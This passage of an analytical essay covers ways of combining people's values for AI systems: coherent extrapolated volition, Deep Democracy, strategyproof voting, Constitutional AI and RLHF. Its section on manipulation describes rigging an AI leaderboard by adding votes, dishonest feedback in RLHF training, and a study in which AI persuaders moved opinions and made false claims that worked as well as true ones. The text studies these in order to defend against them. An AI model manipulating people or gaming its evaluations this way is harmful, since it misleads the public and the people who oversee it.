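Andy Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, illustrates why majorities need such limits. He imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where residents vote on everything that anyone builds. If the Muslim residents want to build a mosque, they will probably lose the vote, because most of their neighbours believe it would teach a false religion. A right to build places of worship would take that decision away from the voters.

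Masley distinguishes "pluralist" democracy, which gives people with different beliefs ways to block decisions, from "homogenizing" democracy, which looks for the majority's true values and imposes them on everyone. He objects to the homogenizing kind, and for the same reason he objects to making AI models match majority opinion. For example, more Americans view Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy, favourably than unfavourably, though he suspects that some confuse Davis with Thomas Jefferson. Masley is glad that the main AI models don't reflect this view.

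In a country, whoever drafts the constitution usually writes the list of rights, and judges then interpret it. For an AI system, it is mostly the developer who writes the list. Whoever writes it can't foresee every case, and a right can block the safest option. If plans Y and Z might kill everyone, the right to 50 points rules out the only plan that doesn't carry that risk. Many constitutions allow exceptions in emergencies, but this gives a lot of power to whoever can declare an emergency.

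A supermajority rule sets a threshold higher than a simple majority, such as two-thirds of the votes. It would not help the small group here, because 90% of people prefer X to Y and 90% prefer Y to Z. Only a threshold above 90% would protect the small group, but it would also let that group block almost anything. For example, if the country already had Z, the small group could block a move to Y that would lose the group 2 points and gain everyone else 8.

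The drafters of a supermajority rule also have to decide which choices need the larger vote, because the rule protects the status quo and helps only when the status quo is safe. If a country requires a two-thirds vote before anyone may build a dangerous AI system, just over a third of voters can block it. But if companies are already building the system and stopping them takes a two-thirds vote, just over a third can keep the work going.

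A veto lets a single group or person block a decision. If the small group could veto any plan, it could insist on Z or demand something even better for itself, since everyone else would get 0 without a deal. People who already have power often decide who gets a veto. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council received their vetoes as the leading victors of the Second World War and can use them to block action against themselves.

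*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) adapts a less drastic veto, the proportional veto, to AI systems that serve people with different goals. A group's power to block options depends on its size, so a tenth of the population could rule out roughly the tenth of the options it considers worst. With only three plans, a tenth of the population can't block even one. But an AI system has a huge range of possible policies, meaning ways of choosing what to do in each situation. The paper measures the volume of this range that a group prefers instead of counting options. This makes the method usable, but it doesn't guarantee safety. If half of all possible policies would be disastrous for a group, blocking the worst tenth would still leave most of the disastrous ones available.

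The last safeguard is to make decisions reversible. The country could adopt X for five years and then review it. That would limit how long the small group suffers, provided the group still has enough power to demand a change after five years. But a review can't reverse an extinction, and a country can also lose the power to reverse its decisions. Several democracies in the 20th century elected leaders who then abolished democracy. Germany recovered, but a country might not get a second chance if such a leader controlled a superintelligent AI.

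Whoever sets the review date also has to judge which decisions people could undo in practice. Requiring decisions to be reversible can prevent useful commitments too. For example, two countries might each agree to stop building dangerous AI only if the other can't easily start again, so a treaty that either could leave at any time might be worthless to both.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

All these safeguards require someone to set limits before the combined values take effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the builders of a superintelligent AI should not be trusted to do this. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act only where those wishes agree.

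Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is to take box A but his *volition* is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had developed further alongside other people.

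Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy. *Spread* means the extrapolation could go several ways. *Muddle* means the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. For example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but would be horrified by this if he hated less. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition and call that a medium-distance extrapolation.

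"Coherent" describes how the AI would combine people's volitions. It would look for strong agreement that no strong disagreement cancels out. The strength and clarity of a wish would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. In the example with three plans, the small group might therefore be able to prevent X.

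The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagines that our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying cheesecake, but not to make people eat it now. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing.

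These rules seem to protect well against the worst outcomes, since almost everyone would presumably object to extinction and an objection needs little support to succeed. But Yudkowsky changed his mind within two days and partly withdrew the rules in the same essay. He worried that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard to correct the programmers' initial design. He decided that a strong enough consensus should perhaps be able to rewrite the whole system, and that the rules about agreement belonged in the first version only if they didn't get in the way.

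Yudkowsky also refuses to build in a bill of rights. He suggests that programmers follow the advice they would give to al-Qaeda if al-Qaeda were building the AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake. They would tell al-Qaeda to extrapolate everyone's wishes rather than permanently write its own moral principles into the AI, and Yudkowsky thinks he should accept the same advice. He says that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He expects the extrapolated wishes of humanity to add a bill of rights later.

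However, nothing guarantees they will. Yudkowsky admits that if 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to take away the influence of the other 20%, or to let anyone create conscious beings and torture them. He considers letting each person's wishes control only their own life, but rejects this as a starting point because individuals could not then change the rules for how they affect one another. A collective system could switch to an individual one later, but not the other way round.

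Yudkowsky would allow the programmers to turn the AI off but not to steer it. They might appoint a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or veto it. Yudkowsky is sure that even a good future would contain something to horrify us, as much of modern America would horrify a visitor from 1800, so the judge could veto a good future as easily as a bad one.

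Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says the proposal is far too difficult for a first attempt at advanced AI and suggests starting with an AI that does a limited task. It also adds a check in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors, but use them only to accept or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if given the power. If the contributors' extrapolated wishes rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

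This gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. But counting everyone equally may not satisfy the people building the AI. A commenter on the Arbital page pointed out that equal counting would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. They might therefore have less reason to cooperate, although Yudkowsky's plan is partly meant to stop people fighting over what the AI should do.

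When people still disagree, Arbital suggests an approach based on Nick Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament. Each person has a delegate who negotiates for them and can use limited influence on whatever matters most to that person. A minority that cares strongly about animals could then protect them without controlling the AI, as long as most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals.

But in Bostrom's original version, the delegates negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) shows how this helps people who want to hurt others. Suppose a few fanatics sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. Each vote they cast for the worst punishment seems to have some chance of winning, so the other delegates will agree to a lesser punishment to avoid it. The lesser punishment can be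 almost arbitrarily terrible if the AI can think of something far worse.

In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this argument and gave a numerical example. In it, 1% of people would create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, so heaven scores 1, hell scores −100 and no future at all scores 0. If a random person became dictator and everyone outside the 1% would choose heaven for all, the expected score for the other 99% would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. This is slightly worse than having no future, so the 1% could demand control of everything in return for not creating hell.

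Like the large group in the three-plan example, the fanatics get their power from a bad fallback. But the large group chose to make a threat, while the fanatics only need to have the preferences they have, so a ban on threats would not stop them.

Cederborg proposes that the AI should ignore any preference about a person unless that preference reflects concern for the person's wellbeing or the person agrees to let it count. This is in effect a right, and it would stop the fanatics. But it is hard to decide which preferences are about someone. If a man is building a biological weapon, his neighbours' wish to stop him is partly about him, and he will not consent to it. A workable rule would have to treat their wish as about their own safety, and the fanatics might then describe their wishes in a similar way. Somebody would have to decide which descriptions to accept, and Yudkowsky wanted to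 avoid leaving such decisions to the programmers.

### Deep Democracy

Yudkowsky's AI would leave people alone where their wishes don't agree. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, Tyler John (2025) wants a system that gives everyone's strongest concerns some influence, including concerns few others share. He defines Deep Democracy as aligning AGI to a process that is "arbitrarily sensitive to every person's entire value function", meaning everything the person values and how strongly they value it.

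John presents Deep Democracy as the next-best option for people who won't align AGI to their own values. They may lack the power to do so, think it would be wrong, or fear that everyone would race to do it first. Under Deep Democracy, 51% of people could not simply impose their wishes on the other 49%, and no dictator could control the future. It would also insure against moral error, because no single moral theory would decide everything.

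In the discussion of his post, John said he favours something like Nash bargaining. Everyone would rate the possible outcomes from 1 to 10, and the outcome with the largest product of ratings would win. A reader asked how this would help if 1% of people cared about the suffering of wild animals, 49% wanted to spread nature and 50% cared about neither. John replied that the first two groups could agree to spread nature without conscious animals, or to look after the animals in it. Only directly opposed wishes, such as minimising and maximising animal suffering, would cancel out.

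Ideally, he would have one bargain cover every issue, so that people could trade what matters less to them for what matters more. Suppose the small group in the earlier example cares mostly about protecting its ancestral land, which the other groups hardly need. A new plan might protect the land and otherwise follow X, with scores of 95, 75 and 70. It would have a higher weighted sum, a better result for the worst-served group and a larger Nash product than X, Y or Z. In cases like this, looking for better plans helps more than arguing about which rule to use.

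John also argues that if a few things are astronomically more valuable than everything else, a compromise is likely to include some of them. This is less of an advantage than it seems for someone who cares only about the average result. If value grows in proportion to the resources spent on it, a guaranteed 1% of the world's resources is worth the same on average as a 1% chance of controlling all of them. For such a person, the case for compromise has to rest on gains from trade and avoiding a destructive contest.

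One reader also questioned why people confident in their moral views should accept an adequate compromise when they could try for a small chance of getting nearly everything they value. The reply was that someone with a lot of power might have a reason to gamble, but that races waste resources and the losers of a grab for power may end up with no share. This is a good argument for people who expect to lose, but a weaker one for the leader of a company that is well ahead.

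Another critic objected that there is no neutral way to give more weight to the views of people who think more is at stake. For example, if the small group says that each of its points is worth ten of anyone else's, its scores become 0, 600 and 620. Y then replaces X as the plan with the highest weighted sum, and nobody can check by measurement whether the group's claim is true. When the fallbacks are 0, Y still has the highest Nash product, because multiplying one group's scores by ten raises every plan's product by the same proportion.

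That is an advantage of John's approach, but it has the same drawback as making everyone's weights add up to one, since people who care intensely about everything get no extra influence. John agreed that no method is fully neutral, but he thinks some are much more neutral than others and would win much broader consent.

The same critic found the proposal vague. A process that deeply responds to everyone's values sounds good almost by definition, and the trade-offs appear only when someone specifies how it works. John admitted that his short post was not specific. Nash bargaining makes the proposal more specific. But another reader had tried it in a model of competing moral views and reported that the results depended heavily on the choice of fallback.

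That reader gave an example of two moral views, one concerned with suffering everywhere and the other only with what happens locally. Measured against the world's present course, option A scores 2 points under the first view and 10 under the second, while option B scores 4 and 6. Multiplying each option's scores gives 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins. Measured against the worst possible world, A scores 10,002 and 12, while B scores 10,004 and 8. The products are now about 120,000 for A and 80,000 for B, so A wins.

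If the fallback when bargaining fails is the worst possible world, people who care about suffering everywhere have far more to lose than others. Almost any deal then counts as a huge gain for them, which weakens their bargaining power and makes them easier to exploit. If the fallback is no future at all, people who think nobody should have children may already be content with it and have no reason to accept anything else.

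John agreed that this is a problem and said he hadn't given it much thought. He expects designers would have to sacrifice someone's interests, or some desirable property of the method, to make it workable. He also accepted that if the bargain no longer leaves everyone better off than the fallback, some people will have no good reason to take part. This is a serious concession because he recommends Deep Democracy partly as a deal most people would prefer to what would happen otherwise.

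The critic's last objection was that ordinary institutions may do just as well. People already make detailed compromises by trading. Laws discourage most small conflicts, and even hostile countries usually prefer a deal to a war. AI companies will probably keep selling many models that follow their customers' instructions, so there may never be a single AGI to align to everyone's values. If the problem is that the poor have too little influence, governments could redistribute wealth.

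John strongly agreed about trade, particularly where people are fairly equal to begin with. Without that equality, a market gives the most influence to the people with the most money, and advanced AI could make the gap much wider. Redistribution would help, but it would not make trade a good way to handle extinction risk, because a company and its customers can agree on a price for a dangerous AI system without asking the people it might kill.

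## Protecting the process against manipulation

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that people report their values honestly and that nobody interferes with the process. But if an aggregate will direct a large budget or a powerful AI system, some people will try to change it. They could threaten others during a bargain, but many of their options don't require a bargain.

Baum defines manipulation as any action that changes an aggregate in a way the actor wants, which is broad enough to cover both ethics lectures and genocide. He sorts manipulations by what they change (standing, measurement or aggregation) and by whether they happen during the system's design or once it is in use.

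| What changes | When | Historical example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Design | Democracies let only men vote | A developer counts only people who are likely to share its values |
| Standing | Use | The Ku Klux Klan used violence to stop Black Americans from voting | Someone makes millions of copies of an AI system that has standing |
| Measurement | Design | The ballot in the 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria had a larger circle for "Yes" | A survey of people's values asks loaded questions |
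| Measurement | Use | Governments forced minorities to give up their cultures | Chatbots change people's opinions just before a survey |
| Aggregation | Design | Politicians drew electoral districts to favour their own party | A developer gives extra weight to groups that agree with it |

The AI examples are hypothetical. When Baum wrote in 2024, few AI systems used social choice, and those were mainly for research. He counts hacking as a change to the design even when outsiders do it, because it alters the system itself.

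Baum's table has no example of manipulating aggregation once a system is in use, but people can do this without changing the rule, for example by adding options. According to Halpern and colleagues, AI training resembles the Borda rule, a classical voting rule that gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins by 60 points to 40. Someone then adds a slightly worse copy of B. The 60 people rank A first, then B, then the copy, and the other 40 rank B first, then the copy, then A. B now wins with 140 points to A's 120.

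Choosing the questions can have a similar effect. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studies LMArena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to compare their answers. Even if every vote is honest, a manipulator could find the language in which a favoured model does best against its rivals, then ask more questions in that language. The researchers tested this by adding up to 10,000 copies of existing votes in the chosen language, about 10% of the total. They note that if developers reuse the website's questions to test later models, those tests will also favour models similar to the manipulator's.

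### Killing the people who disagree

In Baum's most extreme example, one country invests in AI research and another in weapons. The first country builds an extremely powerful AI and, wanting to be fair, designs it to follow the combined values of everyone alive. The second country's army then kills everyone in the first, so the AI follows the values of the people who are left.

If a process for combining people's values counts only living people, it gives a group a reason to kill its rivals, whose values would then no longer count. A process meant to prevent a catastrophe could therefore cause one. The attackers might also miscalculate and destroy themselves. Baum points out that countries considered nuclear war for decades before scientists discovered nuclear winter, which would threaten the attacker too.

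This shows that a catastrophe is possible, but not that aggregation makes one more likely overall. The second country already has some influence over an AI that counts everyone's values. If the first country were building an AI to serve only itself, the second might have a stronger reason to attack before the AI was finished. A powerful AI that follows everyone's values would also presumably try to stop the massacre, since the victims are still alive while the attackers prepare, and their values still count. The most dangerous time would be after the designers announce whose values will count but before the AI can protect anyone.

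Designers could remove the incentive to kill people to change the result by recording everyone's values on a fixed date and still counting those who die later. But someone could tamper with the record, and the record would leave out people born after that date. It would also preserve the effects of earlier killings. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, humanity's combined values might give more weight to nonhumans and future generations.

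### Why lying sometimes pays

Participants can also manipulate an aggregate by misreporting what they want, as in strategic voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, in which some people who preferred Ralph Nader, who had little chance of winning, voted for Al Gore to help him beat George W. Bush.

In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule has this problem. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when:

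- voters rank the options and may put them in any order;
- the rule always picks a single winner, without using chance;
- at least three different options could win.

Under these conditions, either one particular voter always gets the result they like best, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by ranking the options dishonestly.

The Borda rule is easy to manipulate in this way. Suppose three residents rank four projects. Two of them rank the park first, then the library, the car park and the statue. The third prefers the library to the park but otherwise agrees. The park wins with 8 points to the library's 7. If the third resident dishonestly ranks the park last, the park drops to 6 points and the library wins.

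The theorem doesn't establish how often these opportunities arise or whether voters would notice them. The third resident needs a good idea of how her neighbours will vote. But replacing rankings with weights doesn't solve the problem. Gibbard proved a more general result that also covers scores. Unless one person decides everything or only two outcomes are possible, a person's best report can depend on what others report.

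### Changing one report

The three residents who rated quiet streets at 5, 9 and 10 show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose the first resident still wants 5 but reports 0.

| | Honest reports: 5, 9, 10 | False report: 0, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Median (p = 1) | 9 | 9 |
| Mean (p = 2) | 8 | 6.3 |
| Mid-range (p = infinity) | 7.5 | 5 |

Her lie doesn't change the median, but it moves the mean closer to what she wants and the mid-range to exactly what she wants.

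A larger population makes the mean harder for one person to manipulate, but not the mid-range. In the earlier extinction-risk example, one unusual answer among 100 moved the mean by 0.2 percentage points and the mid-range by 10. The settings that researchers recommend for protecting people with unusual values are therefore the easiest for a single liar to exploit. A false report can look exactly like a sincere one, so a rule can't give more influence to sincere outliers without also giving it to liars.

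Other people may start lying too. If the city uses the mean, the resident who wants 9 would respond by reporting 10. The reports would then be 0, 10 and 10, with a mean of 6.7. This would change the result and make the city think its residents are more divided than they are.

The median is hard to manipulate because a resident can move it only by reporting a number on the other side of it. The first resident wants a result below 9, but any report up to 9 leaves the median unchanged, and a higher one raises it. This works when the answers are on a single scale and everyone prefers results closer to their own answer. It also requires an odd number of reports or a suitable way to break ties. For example, if one resident wants 4, another wants 8, and the city takes the midpoint, the first can get 4 by reporting 0.

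The economist Hervé Moulin showed that a city can also resist lies by adding fixed, fictitious reports before taking the median. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) discusses a version that spaces these reports evenly. For three residents, the extra reports are 0, 3.3, 6.7 and 10. The median of all seven numbers is 6.7, whether the first resident reports 5 or 0. The mean gives the same result when everyone exaggerates, but with this method the residents can report honestly.

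### Why the median's protection doesn't carry over

A value system usually contains many weights, and in the commuting example their separate medians didn't add up to one. Freeman and colleagues solve the same problem for budgets by gradually raising the fictitious reports for every project until the medians add up to the whole budget. They prove that nobody can gain by lying under this method, as long as each person judges a budget by the total difference between its shares and their ideal shares.

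This method involves a trade-off between dividing money in proportion to support and avoiding waste. Suppose 100 people want to spend the whole budget on project A and 99 want to spend it all on project B. The version that minimises the total difference from people's reports gives A everything. Another version gives A about 50.3%, in proportion to its support. But with other sets of reports, the proportional version may choose a wasteful budget, meaning that a different budget would be better for someone and worse for no one. Freeman and colleagues prove that only the first version always avoids this kind of waste.

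The guarantee also assumes that people care equally about a gap between the spending they want and the actual spending in any part of the budget. A resident who cares only about parks might still gain by lying, because she wouldn't mind if her lie made the rest of the budget worse. Someone who cares about only one value might likewise gain by lying about how she would weight them all.

Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to everyone's reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) explains that it works as if every voter pulled the result towards their own report with the same force. Reporting a more distant point doesn't increase the force, so a minority can't move the result wherever it wants. With an average, a single person can move the result anywhere if there is no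 limit on what people can report.

Voters can still change the direction of their pull. In one of the paper's examples, the honest result is about 15% further from what a voter wants than the result she gets by lying. The researchers prove that this advantage has no general upper limit. However, a voter needs very particular values to gain a lot, so the researchers expect strong incentives to lie to be rare. In large groups whose members report independently, the advantage has a limit that depends on how people's views are distributed.

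The researchers also describe a possible vicious circle. Voters gain most by moving their reports towards the issues that already divide people. As more voters do this, others have more reason to do the same, and the vote may eventually reflect only the most divisive issue. Designers can reduce this by adjusting the scale to give voters less influence over divisive issues and more over others, but they then have to decide how much each issue should matter.

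### Strategic feedback in AI training

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the people who compare an AI system's answers try to influence its behaviour. They prove that in the worst case, a single dishonest participant can make the result of one existing training method almost as bad as possible for the group. In their example, a person who disagrees strongly with everyone else gains much more influence over the system by pretending to care intensely about a feature of the answers that doesn't matter to anybody.

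They also prove that with k participants, any method under which nobody can gain by lying will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one person's wishes or choose between two fixed options. Either can be terrible for the group.

One proposed method estimates what each participant wants, then takes the median for each feature of the answers. It allows for uncertainty by planning for the least favourable plausible estimate. People then have only a small incentive to lie about their preferences, and the result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of participants and comparisons grow. But the proof assumes that developers can adjust every feature independently. If making an answer kinder also makes it less frank, the guarantee may not hold.

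These proofs cover worst cases and don't show that people who rate AI answers are lying. Most paid raters probably have little to gain by lying. That could change if governments or political movements believed that the ratings would determine how a powerful AI system behaves.

### Changing opinions before measuring them

Rules that resist lies don't help when someone has changed what people honestly think. AI systems are now very good at changing people's minds, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first published in June, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, UK participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, and then rated it again.

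The AI systems moved people's ratings about 13 points towards the position they were arguing for, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the topics and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

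The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

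In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers, so it influenced what people did as well as what they said in a survey.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Going by these figures, a campaign that reached a tenth of the population would move a survey's average by about 1.3 points if it ran just before the survey, and by about 0.2 points if it ran months earlier. A shift of this size could decide the result only if it was close.

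Real campaigns might be less persuasive, because the participants were paid volunteers and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. People's basic values may also be harder to change than their opinions about a policy. But a company could influence many conversations at once by choosing which positions its chatbot argues for. This is especially concerning when the chatbot also interviews people about their values, because the company could influence the answers it is collecting.

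### Comparing the defences

Identity checks prevent one person from reporting many times. Without them, fake residents can shift even the median. In the quiet streets example, two who each report 0 would lower it from 9 to 5. But checks can also exclude people without documents, and some people may support them for that reason. Baum includes voter identification rules among the US policies that politicians have not always decided fairly.

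Random selection makes it harder to flood the process with supporters. If LMArena assigned its questions at random, for example, visitors could no longer favour a model by choosing the language. Similarly, if survey participants were chosen at random and their names kept secret, a campaign would have to persuade the whole population. But each participant then has more influence. Someone who wants to control the median needs 51 people in a panel of 100, but 50,001 in a city of 100,000, so bribery becomes much easier if the panel's names leak.

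Published data and code are the best of these defences against dishonest designers. Outsiders can check the questions, rerun the calculation and see whether another reasonable rule would give a different answer. However, Baum warns that designers could choose an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason. For example, they might test five reasonable rules and announce the one that gives the answer they want. They should therefore publish the rule before collecting any data. Publishing individual reports needs more care, because a vote buyer could use them to check that people did as they were told.

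Robust rules such as the median limit what liars can achieve, but they may also ignore a sincere minority. Designers could instead train a neural network to combine people's reports and penalise it whenever someone could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this approach, which researchers have developed mainly for auctions. An and Du warn that the computer's search for profitable lies can miss some, so a rule that seems safe during training may fail when someone looks harder for a way to cheat it.

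A cooling-off period gives the effects of persuasion time to fade. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared by the follow-up, and the effect of the human persuaders had almost vanished. They didn't measure opinions in between, so this doesn't show that a wait of a few weeks would be enough. Campaigners could also keep going during the wait or save their efforts for the end. Measuring people's values several times, on dates that nobody knows in advance, would make this harder. But some decisions about AI may be too urgent for a long wait, and people may forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

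A city could combine most of these defences by checking identities, drawing a large random sample, publishing its rule in advance and surveying people twice. None of this would stop a government willing to kill or imprison the people it disagrees with.

### Which influence should count as bad

Designers can't block every attempt to change an aggregate. Teachers, campaigners and researchers all influence people's values, and Baum gives the women's suffrage movement as an example of good manipulation. He thinks the circularity problem applies here too, so the standard for separating good influence from bad has to come from outside the aggregate.

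He suggests three possible tests. The first is whether an existing democratic process, such as a country's laws, supports the action. The second is whether the action improves how the system decides who counts, measures their values or combines them. The third is whether an independent ethical theory supports it.

He thinks the third test is necessary because some killings are wrong only under that test. If a dictatorship kills people to influence an AI system, its laws don't come from a democratic process, so the killing isn't wrong under the first test. If only living people have standing, it isn't wrong under the second either.

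Asking the public in advance which kinds of influence are acceptable may not remove the need for an outside standard, because people's answers can change. Most people would reject murder and bribery, but suppose 70% also say that chatbots should not try to change voters' minds. A company runs a chatbot campaign to do this anyway, and afterwards 60% of people say they don't object. Designers would then have to decide which survey to follow.

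The first survey seems more trustworthy, because the company hadn't yet influenced anyone. But we can't establish from either survey that earlier opinions should count for more. That principle would also give the wrong answer about women's suffrage, which many people supported only after campaigners persuaded them. Baum's claim therefore seems correct. To explain why the change of opinion about suffrage was progress and the change caused by the company was manipulation, we need a view about what makes persuasion legitimate.

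The claim matters less for the worst kinds of manipulation. In almost any survey, before or after a campaign, people would condemn murder and fake identities. The claim matters most for persuasion, where outside standards also conflict. Suppose a chatbot changes people's minds with a large number of true facts. Someone who cares only about the consequences may approve if the new opinions lead to better decisions, while someone who thinks people should reach their own conclusions may object that nobody had time to consider so many claims. Whoever chooses between these standards gains some control over the result.

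Baum suggests a hybrid in which an AI system mainly maximises total happiness and follows people's combined values only where doing so doesn't significantly reduce that happiness. This would limit what manipulators could achieve, but the designers would have made the most important choice themselves. Baum admits that other ethical frameworks can also be manipulated. For instance, someone could alter how much happiness certain beings can feel.

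A more modest standard would list a few acts, such as killing people or inventing participants, and ensure that nobody gains influence over the aggregate by committing them. People with very different moral views could accept such a list. But it would not settle how far companies may go in using chatbots to persuade people, which is often legal and likely to be far more common than the listed acts.

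## Building the combined values into an AI system

Even if researchers agreed on a fair set of combined values, a developer would still have to train an AI system to follow them. The two main ways to do this are to train a model to follow a document that the public helped write, and to train it on people's choices between its answers. Anyone can read the document and object to it. People's choices can capture details that nobody thought to write down, but the training combines them automatically, and few participants would realise that they are voting on how the model behaves.

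### Writing the rules with the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the researchers trained a model on the resulting rules. They built on Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method in which a list of written principles, called a constitution, guides the training. A model drafts an answer, critiques it against one of the principles and revises it, and the developers train the model on the revisions. An AI model also compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the developers use these choices in place of human comparisons.

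Participants used the online platform Polis to contribute 1,127 statements about how the AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, then kept those that scored well on group-aware consensus. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups, and a statement's score was roughly its support in one group multiplied by its support in the other.

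Suppose the larger group contains 80% of participants. A statement with 95% support in that group and 30% in the smaller one has 82% support overall, but it scores 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.29. A statement with 75% support in both groups scores 0.56, so it ranks higher. The measure protects the smaller group much as the Nash product does. It also leaves out whatever divides the groups, so if they split over whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, neither view would enter the constitution.

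The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers. About half of the concepts and values in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic's staff wrote. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

The merging matters because Constitutional AI picks a principle at random for each comparison. If three principles favour frankness and one favours kindness, frankness decides three times as many comparisons. Each value is therefore weighted by the number of principles about it, although nobody asked participants how much each value should count. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution is an aggregate of people's preferences, and that someone must still use discretion when its principles conflict.

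Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, using the same procedure. The public's model showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. The bias test measures how often a model relies on stereotypes, and it includes questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson had trouble using a phone. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and on evaluations of helpfulness and harmlessness, and they expressed similar political views.

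Because only the constitution differed, this is a fairly good test of its effect. It doesn't show that public involvement was necessary, since a small team could have written the same principles about impartiality. The similar political views also suggest that replacing half of a constitution may change a model less than one would expect. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle about disability rights that came from this research.

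OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), the company published a first draft on 8 May 2024 so that people could understand and discuss its choices. It then ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

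OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the company's main consultation, an August 2025 survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide. Participants ranked possible answers to contentious questions, and OpenAI compared their views with the Model Spec. It found that participants largely agreed with the document and made changes based on the disagreements.

OpenAI started from its own document, whereas Anthropic's participants could propose principles from scratch. Starting from an existing document is practical, but people's agreement on the questions OpenAI asked is weak evidence of what they think about rules it didn't ask about. A survey of 1,000 people can also show that people in general accept a rule without showing whether the people of any one country do. If the 1,000 came in equal numbers from 20 countries, there would be 50 from each, and a random sample of 50 has a margin of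 error of about 14 percentage points.

OpenAI also had to get its models to follow the Model Spec. It reported preliminary results in which they did so significantly better than its best system from the previous May. It attributed most of the gain to better alignment and some to changes in the rules, and said there was still a lot of room for improvement. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI is investing in more public feedback of this kind to help keep humanity in control of AI, although a company can still ignore the feedback it collects.

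### How comparisons become a vote

When developers train a model on people's comparisons, they usually use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A scoring model learns to give each answer a number, so that the difference between two numbers predicts how often people choose one answer over the other:

```
chance that people choose A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))
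```

The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 50% if their scores are equal and 73% if A's score is 1 point higher. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

An and Du call this a "hidden ballot" in the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the predictions fit people's choices. Halpern and colleagues show why the fitting amounts to a vote. If people have compared every pair of answers and each answer can have any score, the best fit makes each answer's predicted rate of winning against a randomly chosen rival equal its real rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted rate, so the scores rank answers by how often people prefer them to a random rival, which is also how the Borda rule ranks them.

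The Borda rule favours answers that are acceptable to many people over answers that some love and others hate. This can be useful when people disagree about something dangerous, but it can also make a model bland. An and Du suggest that models may sound like a "safe average" partly because of this rule, not only because developers trained them to be cautious.

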